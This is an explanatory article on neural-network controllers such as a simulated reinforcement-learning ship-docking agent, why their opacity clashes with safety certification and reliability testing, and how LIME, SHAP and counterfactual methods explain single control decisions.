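# Black-box neural-network controllers, safety requirements and the limits of post-hoc explanation

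## What is a neural-network controller, and in what sense is it a black box?

A controller is a rule that maps the measured state of a physical system to a command. A ship's autopilot, for example, turns a compass heading into a rudder angle. In a neural-network controller, the rule is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets those numbers. Such a controller can control a vessel, a robot or a chemical plant well even though nobody, including its designers, can say why it gives one command rather than another. This is a problem when a regulator or an owner wants evidence that the machine is safe before it goes into service. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to make such opaque models more understandable, often by studying only the commands a network gives for chosen inputs.

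### Controllers that an engineer can read

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Examples in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Maneuvering and Control of Marine Vehicles* include a jet aircraft, a nuclear reactor and the US economy. For a marine vessel, the notes give the rudder angle as the input, the heading as the output and a gyrocompass as the sensor. The plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future commands and disturbances, determines how the plant will behave next. For a ship on flat water, the state includes its position, heading and velocities.

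A controller and a plant form a closed loop when each command changes the state from which the controller computes the next command. *Low-level Control Systems of AUVs* (Randeni, 2026), a lecture on autonomous underwater vehicles, starts with the example of a household water tank. A float measures the water level, and the inlet valve opens in proportion to the shortfall and closes when the water reaches the set point.

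The float valve is a proportional controller. A proportional-derivative controller adds a second term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. With e for the error (desired value minus measured value) and u for the command, the whole rule is:

u = Kp·e + Kd·(de/dt)

In the control textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) rewrite this rule as u = Kp·(e + Td·de/dt), where Td = Kd/Kp. They interpret the bracket as a straight-line forecast of the error Td seconds ahead. Both gains therefore have a plain meaning. Kp sets how strongly the controller responds, and the ratio of Kd to Kp is how many seconds ahead the rule extrapolates.

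An engineer can also work out what the gains will do before switching the controller on. The course page *PID Control* considers a turn from a heading of 0° to 20° under the proportional term alone, using a simple ship model in which the turning rate follows the rudder with a lag of 10 seconds. A gain with the wrong sign makes the loop unstable. With the right sign and a magnitude up to 0.025, the ship reaches the new heading without oscillating. Above that, it swings past the heading and back, and the swings grow with the gain. One line of algebra gives this threshold, and the same algebra shows that adding a derivative gain of 1 second raises it to (1 + 1)²/(4 × 10) = 0.1, so the proportional gain can be four times as large before the ship starts to oscillate.

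These results hold for the model of the ship, but plant models never match real systems exactly, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes. The derivative term also amplifies sensor noise, which is one reason many plants run without it. Still, controllers of this family, usually with a third term that accumulates past errors, are standard in industry. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were of this kind.

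### How a network comes to steer

A network can replace the formula in the same loop, taking the measured state as input and returning a command. One of two common ways to produce such a network is imitation. Someone records the states that an existing controller or a human pilot encountered and the commands given in response, and training adjusts the network until its commands are close to the recorded ones. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of training in general terms, with a learner that takes a set of inputs and their desired outputs and returns a function. The recorded data do not directly constrain that function's output in states far from any in the records.

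Reinforcement learning needs no recorded commands. The network issues commands, the plant (nearly always a simulated one) responds, and a reward function written by the designers assigns the result a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the controller a policy. The method appeals to engineers because they do not have to give the learning algorithm equations for the plant, though they do need a simulator or a machine on which the algorithm can fail many times.

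A well-documented example is a controller that docks a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, and Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, tried to explain this controller, which they took from earlier work. Docking suits reinforcement learning because it is hard to model. Wind and current affect the vessel more at low speed, and it has almost no room to deviate near the quay. The controller handles the approach, from as far as 400 m away, and the berthing, but not the fastening of the vessel.

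It has nine inputs:

- the distance to the berthing point along the vessel's own two axes, and the difference between the actual and the desired heading;
- the forward speed, the sideways speed and the rate of turn;
- the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle;
- a flag that is 1 if the vessel has touched something and 0 otherwise, which matters only in training.

The controller's five commands go to three thrusters. The two at the stern can swivel, and for each the controller sets a force between −70 and 100 kilonewtons and an angle between −90 and 90 degrees. The third sits in a tunnel at the bow and pushes sideways with up to 50 kilonewtons either way.

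The designers put much of their effort into the reward. It gives up to 2.5 points per step for closeness to the berthing point and, once the vessel is near, up to 2.5 more for the right heading. Contact with the harbour deducts 600 points and ends the attempt. With the obstacle penalty in place, the controller kept the vessel away from the berth during training, because the quay is an obstacle. The designers therefore added a reward term for shrinking the distance. They also trained the controller in stages, first on holding position, berthing from close by and reaching the area from outside the harbour, and then on the full task. Training settled after about 6 million interactions, each consisting of a state, a command and a reward. An attempt lasted at most 2,500 steps, so the controller made at least 2,400 attempts at docking.

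All of this took place in a simplified simulator, which treats the vessel as a rigid body with constant damping and the harbour as a polygon. The training did not include the international rules for preventing collisions at sea or the harbour's speed limits. The simulator is stricter than reality in one respect, since it counts even the gentlest touch of the quay as a crash.

### Inside the network

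The nine inputs pass through two hidden layers of 400 units each. Every unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and an offset, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The second layer does the same with the 400 results of the first. Five output units then combine the 400 results of the second layer, and a final function squeezes each total into the range from −1 to 1, which corresponds to the limits of the thrusters. Counting the weights and offsets of this fully connected network gives its size:

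| Step | Weights | Offsets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first layer | 9 × 400 = 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| First to second layer | 400 × 400 = 160,000 | 400 | 160,400 |
| Second layer to commands | 400 × 5 = 2,000 | 5 | 2,005 |
| Total | 165,600 | 805 | 166,405 |

The network's calculations are open to inspection and mathematically simple, so anyone with the file can compute any command by hand, given enough time. But while the proportional-derivative controller has two numbers, each with a physical meaning for the ship, the network has about 166,000, most of which link one hidden unit to another rather than to a distance, speed or force. The layer sizes don't help explain the network either, because the designers found them by trial and error.

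In any single state, each hidden unit is either on or off. With that pattern fixed, every command (before the final squeeze) is a weighted sum of the nine inputs, which an engineer could read much as she reads Kp and Kd. But a small movement of the vessel can switch some units, and then a different sum applies. The controller is hard to understand because there are so many of these sums and it is hard to know which states each one covers.

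Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, describe the contrast as one between explicit and implicit systems. Control theory developed around explicit systems, which engineers write down as equations, and its notions of stability and robustness apply to those equations. A neural network is an implicit description derived from data. They consider the move to such descriptions notably harder than control theory's earlier move from continuous time to the discrete steps of digital computers.

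### Two senses of "black box"

*An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for humans to understand.

Secrecy produces the first situation. Guidotti and colleagues mention COMPAS, which scores the risk that an offender will commit another crime, and whose owner kept its workings a trade secret. A shipyard that buys an autopilot in a sealed unit may also be unable to see how it works, even if the unit contains a proportional-derivative controller. Disclosure or a little experimentation can solve this problem. If the yard knows the form of the rule, it can recover the rule completely with two tests: the response to a constant error of one degree gives Kp, and the response to an error passing through zero at one degree per second gives Kd.

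The docking controller is a black box in the second sense. Its researchers have every weight and still cannot say how the network arrives at its commands, so further disclosure would not help them. A network can also be a black box in both senses, as when a supplier withholds one that would be unreadable anyway. Requiring suppliers to open their files would then remove only the secrecy.

Many explanation methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, even when its weights are available. This is necessary for a sealed product but a slightly odd choice for the docking network, whose weights can be examined. The advantage is that such methods work on any model, including the next version of the same controller if its design changes.

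### The explanation problem

The controller is a function f that takes a state x and returns a command f(x). Someone can choose states x₁, …, xₙ and observe the commands f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The task is to turn these pairs into an account of f that a person can use.

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish several explanation problems that are often given the same name. Model explanation produces a second, comprehensible function that imitates the controller f across all its inputs. Outcome explanation gives only the reasons for f's output on one particular input x. Inspection shows some aspect of f's behaviour, such as a curve of how one command varies with one input. In transparent box design, the designer avoids the need to explain a black box by training a comprehensible model on the data from the start.

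Their definitions are for classifiers, which sort cases into labelled classes. A controller outputs continuous quantities, so an imitation can be nearly right, and one has to decide how close is close enough. A classifier's accuracy is its agreement with the true labels, while an imitation's fidelity is its agreement with the black box. Fidelity carries over directly to controllers, but accuracy does not, because nobody has a list of the true thruster commands for Trondheim harbour. The controller itself can be judged only by whether the vessel reaches the berth.

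The difficulty of the task depends on whether the investigator can query the model at will or has only a fixed record of past decisions, and on whether she knows all the inputs the model uses. Guidotti and colleagues found too little literature on these two conditions to comment. A developer with the docking simulator can query the model and knows all its inputs, while an accident investigator with a voyage log may have neither advantage.

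Whether a person can use an account of the controller also depends on who that person is. Gjærum and colleagues distinguish the developer, who can spend an afternoon on one manoeuvre and wants to find the controller's mistakes, from the seafarer on board, who has seconds to decide whether to take over while also watching other instruments. An account that helps the developer may therefore be useless to the seafarer.

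Three distinctions recur in the literature, and each is independent of the others:

- An intrinsic explanation is the model itself, when the model is simple enough to read, as the proportional-derivative rule is. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, from a separate method, for a model that is not.
- A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the thrust at a particular moment twenty metres from the quay. A global one accounts for the model over its whole range of inputs. There are degrees in between, because a method can explain a group of similar situations together.
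- A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs. A model-specific method needs a particular kind of model, as integrated gradients does: it works from the slopes of the network's own function, so the model must be one that has slopes to compute.

A readable copy of the docking controller, for example, is post-hoc and model-agnostic, and people can use it for local or for global explanation.

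### What runs on real machines

Learned controllers have had limited use outside simulation. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas cite a network that carried out manipulation tasks with a dexterous robotic hand. Their clearer example of work on hardware is Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that learned to walk on a flat surface and then handled moderately difficult ground and obstacles that its training had not included. These research results, from 2021 or earlier, show that a trained network can control a physical machine, but not that one is in routine, safety-critical service in 2026.

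Neural-network control is less well documented at sea. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) notes that neural networks had reached both the control and the perception systems of marine robots, and calls their opacity an obstacle to safe use in real operations. The Trondheim controller has docked only simulated vessels, as has the one in *Towards Using Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Docking of Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, which tried several combinations of sensors and starting procedures in its own simulator. Gjærum and colleagues cite Falco and Yara Birkeland as promising autonomous ships, but a ship can be autonomous without a neural network controlling its thrusters, and they do not claim that either vessel has one.

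As late as 2025, Ullrich and colleagues wrote that artificial intelligence could bring a new level of autonomy to safety-critical physical systems, but that a lack of safety assurance was holding it back.

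## Why do safety requirements conflict with a controller that cannot be read?

Before a control program that could injure people goes into service, its developer normally has to present a safety case to a regulator, a ship's classification society or a customer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument usually depends on engineers having written the program from a list of requirements and being able to point to the lines that meet each one. They cannot do this with a trained network, so several steps of the argument fail.

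### The steps of a conventional safety case

Aviation's safety requirements are among the strictest. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin et al., 2020) gives a typical top-level requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per hour of flight. Under ARP4754A, a standard for developing aircraft systems, engineers work out which combinations of faults could cause such a failure, then refine the requirement until every component has its own complete specification. For software components, another standard, DO-178C, sets out the checks that the finished program does exactly what its specification describes.

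A hand-written docking program would go through the same steps. The figures here are invented for illustration:

| Step | Result for the docking program |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The vessel strikes the quay hard enough to injure people |
| System requirement | Within 20 m of the quay, the vessel approaches at no more than 0.2 m/s |
| Software requirement | If the distance is below 20 m and the approach speed is above 0.2 m/s, command reverse thrust |
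| Code | One "if" statement, labelled with the number of the requirement |
| Tests | Cases on either side of both limits, with a record of which code the tests ran |

A reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, or trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. A line that traces to no requirement may do something nobody intended, so the developer has to justify it or remove it.

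Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, the tests must run every line and also show that each part of a condition can change the outcome by itself. The "if" statement above has two parts joined by "and", so it needs three cases: both parts true, only the distance part true, and only the speed part true. Engineers also test how the software handles problems, and Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* mentions equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

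None of these steps measures the software's failure rate. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to the aircraft, and regulators accept disciplined development and checking in place of a number for the software's share of it. Confidence in the software therefore depends heavily on people being able to read it.

### Where the argument fails for learned weights

The first two steps still work when the controller cannot be read. A hazard analysis is about the vessel and the quay, and a speed limit near the quay makes sense whatever computes the thrust.

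The conflict starts when engineers try to turn a system requirement into a software requirement for the neural network. Clavière and colleagues argue that this is usually impossible, because nobody can write a correct and complete specification of what the network should do. Engineers normally have a set of example inputs with the desired outputs, which specifies the behaviour only at those points.

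The Trondheim docking controller learned from a reward, which is a poor substitute for a requirement because it only deducts points for a collision instead of forbidding it. A full-length attempt can earn at most 12,500 points for position and heading. If the controller hits the harbour, it loses 600 points plus whatever it would have earned in the remaining steps. A controller that hits the quay once in a thousand attempts therefore loses at most about 13 points per attempt on average, roughly 0.1% of the possible total. Training can easily miss a difference that small, but a port authority would care a great deal about those collisions.

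Engineers can still write partial requirements, each pairing a condition on the network's inputs with a condition on its outputs. For example, they might require that the stern thrusters not push forward when the quay is close ahead and the vessel is moving fast. Clavière and colleagues describe such rules as progress towards a fuller specification, but the rules cover only the situations that someone thought of.

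A neural-network controller can be hard to prove safe even when its specification is complete. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up which turn to advise in a set of tables that take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. Researchers replaced the tables with 45 small networks that together need about 3 megabytes. The tables specify exactly what the networks should output, and on some measures the networks do better, for instance by alerting the aircraft earlier. But the networks only approximate the tables, and Clavière and colleagues point out that their complexity left the system without a proof that no collision can happen. Training does not guarantee that a network meets its specification, so verification may fail because the network does not meet it.

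Reviewers also cannot trace the docking network's requirements to particular weights. No subset of the weights implements the speed limit, and a single weight in the first layer can influence all five thruster commands. A reviewer therefore cannot find out which requirement justifies that weight. She also cannot ask the developer to remove it as unjustified, because removing it could change every command.

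Full code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but says very little about how it behaves. The code that runs the network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and check whether a sum is positive. A single docking state will normally switch some of the 800 hidden units on and leave others off, so one test can run every line and take both branches of the only decision. Counting branches is informative in ordinary software because that is where behaviour changes, but where a network's behaviour changes depends on its learned weights.

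One could count each hidden unit as a branch instead. Testing every unit both on and off is still easy, but the commands depend on the combination. In normal operation the contact flag stays at 0 and eight inputs vary. Each of the 400 units in the first layer divides that eight-dimensional space along a flat boundary, and 400 such boundaries can create at most

C(400,0) + C(400,1) + … + C(400,8) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁶

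regions, where C(400,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of 400. At a million tests per second, one test in each region would take about 490 years, and the second layer divides the regions further. The number of regions that a real vessel could reach may be far smaller. Nobody needs a test in every one of them either, but without some such count it is hard to say what fraction of the behaviour a test campaign has covered.

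Retraining a network invalidates the evidence the developer has collected. When a test exposes a fault in ordinary software, a programmer changes a few lines, works out which requirements the change affects and repeats the tests for them. Retraining, however, can change all of a network's weights. After the docking controller's reward was changed, its designers could not have relied on the earlier test results for obstacle avoidance, for example, because the new network might avoid obstacles differently.

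A neural network with fixed weights can return the same command for the same state every time, but it is still difficult to predict that command for states nobody has tried. This difficulty is separate from randomness, although EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, describes AI systems on its working group's page as fundamentally non-deterministic.

### The margins of a linear controller

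For linear controllers, engineers can also use stability margins as evidence. A stability margin is how far the real plant can depart from the engineer's model before the closed loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the plant's response can exceed the modeled response. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle, which engineers can convert into a delay in seconds.

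Take the simple ship model from before, whose turning rate follows the rudder with a lag of 10 seconds, under a controller with Kp = 0.1 and Kd = 1. With these values the derivative term exactly cancels the ship's lag. If τ is the delay between measuring the heading and moving the rudder, the heading error e then obeys

de/dt = −0.1 · e(t − τ)

apart from a transient that dies out. The loop is stable as long as 0.1·τ is less than π/2, so it tolerates a delay of up to 15.7 seconds. If the actual delay is 5 seconds, the ship can respond up to π/2 ÷ (0.1 × 5) ≈ 3.1 times as strongly to its rudder as the model predicts.

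A reviewer can check this in a few minutes. The result also covers every manoeuvre that the model describes, including those that nobody tried.

No comparable calculation exists for the docking network as a whole. An engineer could fix one on-off pattern of the hidden units, treat the resulting weighted sums as a linear controller and compute its margins. But the vessel would soon move into a region with a different pattern, and switching between controllers that are each stable can produce an unstable loop. Researchers have adapted stability theory to some learned controllers, but Ullrich and colleagues note that these methods do not apply to learned systems in general.

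The loss of stability margins matters for any controller trained in a simulator, because those margins measure how much mismatch between training and deployment a controller can tolerate. Ullrich and colleagues expect such mismatch from sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration, and they warn that even small shifts in the data can have a large effect on learned systems. However, the margins of a conventional, hand-written docking controller would hold only near the conditions for which its engineers computed them, because thrusters have limits and water resistance is not linear.

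### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If nobody can read the controller, the obvious alternative is to run it for long enough. Suppose that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a developer needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years, to support a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and the developer must start counting again after retraining the controller.

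Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this case for ordinary programs. They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The combined failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently. But people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, and showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as before. Three docking networks trained in the same simulator with the same reward would face the same objection.

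Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after n hours without a failure, if she began with no strong opinion about the failure rate. Her probability of another n hours without a failure is only about one half. To end up confident in a rate of 10⁻⁹ after any feasible test, she would have had to be almost that confident at the start. For a conventional program, she can get some of that initial confidence by reading the design, but she cannot do this for the docking network.

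Simulation can supply the hours of testing, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated plant. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would accumulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. The Trondheim simulator is simplified, and no number of simulated hours gives evidence about how the controller handles a situation the simulator leaves out. Someone would still have to show that such situations cause trouble less than once in a billion hours, which is the problem the simulation was meant to solve.

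Testing works well for modest safety targets. If a ferry operator accepts one failed docking in 10,000, the rule of three requires 30,000 dockings without a failure. A vessel that docks 20 times a day reaches that number in about four years, and a small fleet reaches it in months. Test conditions have to match those of later service, and the operator must not change the controller in the meantime. Other search methods can focus on likely failures. Clavière and colleagues discuss falsification, which looks for trajectories that violate a safety property, and stress that it can prove a system unsafe but never safe.

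### What the rules require in late 2026

Regulators have recognised the problem for some years. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that it can be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking the system's requirements down into requirements for its parts.

EASA has responded by moving part of the safety argument from the code to the data and the training. Under its early proposal for "learning assurance", quoted in Aviation Today (2021), developers would show that their data sets are correct, complete and representative, and that a model trained on a sample performs adequately on data it has not seen. EASA also wanted to open the black box "as much as practicable". EASA has since treated learning assurance and explainability as separate concepts in its guidance.

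EASA's current scheme includes AI assurance, which covers requirements, verification, robustness testing, control of data and monitoring in service. It also includes transparency and explainability, under which users, organisations and authorities should get the information they need to understand the system's function, limitations and outputs, at a level that suits the context. An applicant could meet much of this with a well-documented operating range and clear warnings to the crew, without explaining what any hidden unit does. EASA also says that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

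EASA is turning these ideas into regulation. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet replied to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

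EASA's current proposal would not cover an aircraft controller trained, like the docking network, by reinforcement learning. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In June, EASA (2026) addressed reinforcement learning in draft guidance that also covers systems operating without a human present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

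The industry standard is at a similar stage. A joint committee of EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, has worked since 2019 on a document, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, on developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's own page gave 31 December 2026. As of October 2026, the document is therefore either still a draft or very new, so few developers can have taken a product through it.

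The standards for cars had a similar gap. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, was not developed with data-driven systems in mind. ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as built but not well enough, calls for quantitative targets but does not define them for AI. ISO has since published a specification on AI, listed below with the main documents for industrial plants.

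| Document | Standing | Evidence, and the place of explainability |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software | Second edition, 2010 | Development techniques graded by risk; advises against AI for fault correction at all but the lowest safety level |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI | Technical report, 2024, with no binding requirements | Sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them; explainability is one risk factor among several |
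| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Still in preparation in 2025 | Meant to turn the report's approach into requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, December 2024 | Safety requirements for the AI component, evidence about data, and an assurance argument |
| *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | Voluntary guidance from US, Australian and partner agencies, December 2025 | Human oversight, testing and fail-safe mechanisms; opacity counts as a risk |

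For autonomous ships, authorities and classification societies in the early 2020s mostly relied on a 2013 circular of the International Maritime Organization, which requires the designer of an unconventional ship to show that it is as safe as a conventional one. The designer can choose what evidence to present, but the circular gives little guidance on what would be sufficient for a neural network.

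Across these industries, the established standards were developed before learned controllers were a practical concern, and the newer texts are mostly drafts, reports or voluntary guidance. Where explainability appears in the newer texts, it is listed alongside testing, data and human oversight, so a developer could not satisfy any of them with an explanation alone.

### Is explainability the right thing to ask for?

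Glomsrud and colleagues (2019) raised this question for ships in *Trustworthy versus Explainable AI in Autonomous Vessels*. According to the summary by Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, they argue that trustworthiness is broader than explainability and depends on matching different kinds of explanation to the needs of different users. On this account, explanations still have a role, but explainability should not be treated as the goal.

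Being able to read a controller does not guarantee that it is safe. The proportional controller with the wrong sign, described earlier, is readable but makes the ship unstable. An opaque controller might be acceptable if a mathematical proof covered the closed loop, or if a simple monitor could override it in time. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) sets out a method for building the safety argument for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Its case study is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without running out of energy, spending too long in unsafe zones or hitting obstacles. All three requirements concern the vehicle, and an assessor can understand them without looking inside the network.

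Explanations may also increase trust in a controller without making it more trustworthy. Ranjan and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on self-driving vehicles, most of which used driving simulators or videos, with a median of 40 participants. Explanations generally increased trust, though not always by a statistically significant amount, and they improved understanding, as the studies measured it, in every case. Such questionnaires measure how people feel about a vehicle but cannot show whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, an explanation that makes passengers more comfortable does harm. Ranjan and colleagues add that researchers have hardly tested whether explanations build trust in vessels.

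Kuznietsov and colleagues call explainability one necessary element of trustworthy AI, alongside robustness, data governance and human oversight. Developers can use explanations to find and correct faults, auditors to inspect a model, and investigators to trace a failure after an accident. "Necessary" seems too strong for safety in the narrow sense, since a proof or a monitor could in principle work without any explanation of the network. The practical argument is more convincing. A developer with a limited test budget has to choose which of the countless possible docking states to try, and somebody has to state the right property before a proof or a monitor can check it. If an explanation suggested that the bow thruster's command depended heavily on the distance to the nearest obstacle, a naval engineer would know to ask what happens when the distance sensor is wrong, and could write a requirement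 and tests for it.

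## What does probing the inputs reveal about a single control decision?

An engineer who can query a controller can change one input, such as the distance to the quay, and see how the command changes. Several explanation methods do this systematically for a single decision. They are model-agnostic, meaning they don't depend on the controller's internal structure. LIME and SHAP give each input a number, called a feature attribution, for how much it contributed to the command. Counterfactual methods look for the nearest state in which the controller would have given a different command.

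The differences between them are easiest to see on a controller small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it balances a pole and has two inputs, the tilt θ and the rate of tilt ω. The motor cannot push harder than 1 in either direction, so the controller clips its result:

u = 2θ + 0.5ω, clipped to the range from −1 to 1

At θ = 0.6 and ω = 0.4, the sum is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the command is 1. How much of that command comes from the tilt, and how much from the rate?

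### LIME: a linear fit around one state

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It replaces the black box f near one state x with a linear formula g, in four steps:

1. Create a few thousand variations z of the state by changing its inputs at random.
2. Query the black box for the command f(z) at each one.
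3. Give each variation a weight that falls with its distance D from the original state: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
4. Choose the coefficients of g that minimise the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², with a penalty or a limit on the number of inputs that g uses.

The coefficients of g are the explanation, and the width σ determines how much variations far from x count in the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues worked mainly with text and images, which they varied by removing words or greying out patches. For a controller, the variations are changes to numerical inputs.

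For the pole, the nearest state in which the clipping stops is 0.4/√(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.19 away. If all the samples lie closer than that, every sampled command is 1, and the best fit is the constant 1, with zero weight on both inputs.

Widening the fit changes the weights. With many evenly spread samples, the weights are about 0.58 for the tilt and 0.15 for the rate at σ = 0.5, and about 0.68 and 0.17 at σ = 1. Neither fit recovers the coefficients of 2 and 0.5 in the controller's formula, because many of the samples still fall where the command is clipped.

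Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear formula may not be faithful if the model bends sharply near x, and they suggest measuring how well g fits the samples and reporting the result to the user. This is good advice, but it would not reveal a problem with the narrow fit here, because a constant fits those samples perfectly.

LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. The equivalent for a docking controller would be a thruster command that depends on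 an input no seafarer would consider relevant.

### Shapley values: dividing the command among the inputs

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. For a controller, the participants are the inputs and the proceeds are the command. The rule requires knowing what the command would be if some inputs were absent. A network cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst replaces each missing input with a reference value, called a baseline. For the pole, a natural baseline is zero for both inputs, which means the pole is upright and still.

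The analyst then switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, notes how much each switch changes the command, and averages over all the orders:

| Order | Added by the tilt | Added by the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt first | 1 (from 0 to 1) | 0 (the command stays at 1) |
| Rate first | 0.8 (from 0.2 to 1) | 0.2 (from 0 to 0.2) |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

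φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the command when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The factor in front is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. Instead of one baseline state, SHAP normally uses a background set of recorded states and defines v(S) as the average command given the actual values of the inputs in S. The attributions then sum to the actual command minus the average command. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with a particular set of weights in place of its distance weights. Their version of this regression, Kernel SHAP, works on any model.

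They proved that, among attributions of this additive kind, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must sum to the output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. The theorem supports averaging over orders but not any particular baseline, and the attributions depend heavily on the baseline. If the pole's baseline is θ = 0.5 and ω = 0, the command there is already 1 and both inputs get zero. If the baseline is θ = 0.6 and ω = −2, the tilt gets zero and the rate gets the entire 0.8 difference in the command.

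The narrow LIME fit assigns weights of 0 and 0 to the two inputs, while Shapley values measured against an upright, still pole are 0.9 and 0.1. Both results are correct because they measure different things. The LIME weights are zero because the motor is already at its limit, so a slight change in the state would not change the command. This does not mean that the controller ignores the tilt. The Shapley values show how much each input contributed to raising the command from 0, its value for an upright, still pole, to 1. An engineer worried about small sensor errors needs the LIME weights, while an investigator who wants to know why the motor was at full power needs the Shapley values.

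### Counterfactuals: the nearest state with a different command

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the state that would have changed the command. For the pole, the command drops below 1 if the tilt falls by more than 0.2 or the rate by more than 0.8. If both can change, the smallest combined change reduces the tilt by slightly more than 0.188 and the rate by slightly more than 0.047. An engineer can use these values to judge how far the zero weights from the narrow LIME fit can be relied on.

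Because a controller's commands are continuous, almost any change of state alters them a little, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) handles this with a search that starts from a state x and its command y. It looks for another state x′, with command y′, that makes |x − x′| − (y − y′)² small, which favours a small change of state and a large change of command. The search also prefers to change few inputs. A user can instead name a command and ask why the controller did not choose it. The balance between these aims has to be tuned, and different settings give different explanations.

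The search uses a linear model tree, a readable approximation of the network that splits the state space into regions and has one linear formula in each. The program solves the optimisation problem in each region in turn, from the closest in the tree to the furthest. It then passes the state it finds to the network and reports the network's command rather than the tree's. Errors in the tree therefore cannot make the explanation false, but they can make the search miss a closer counterfactual.

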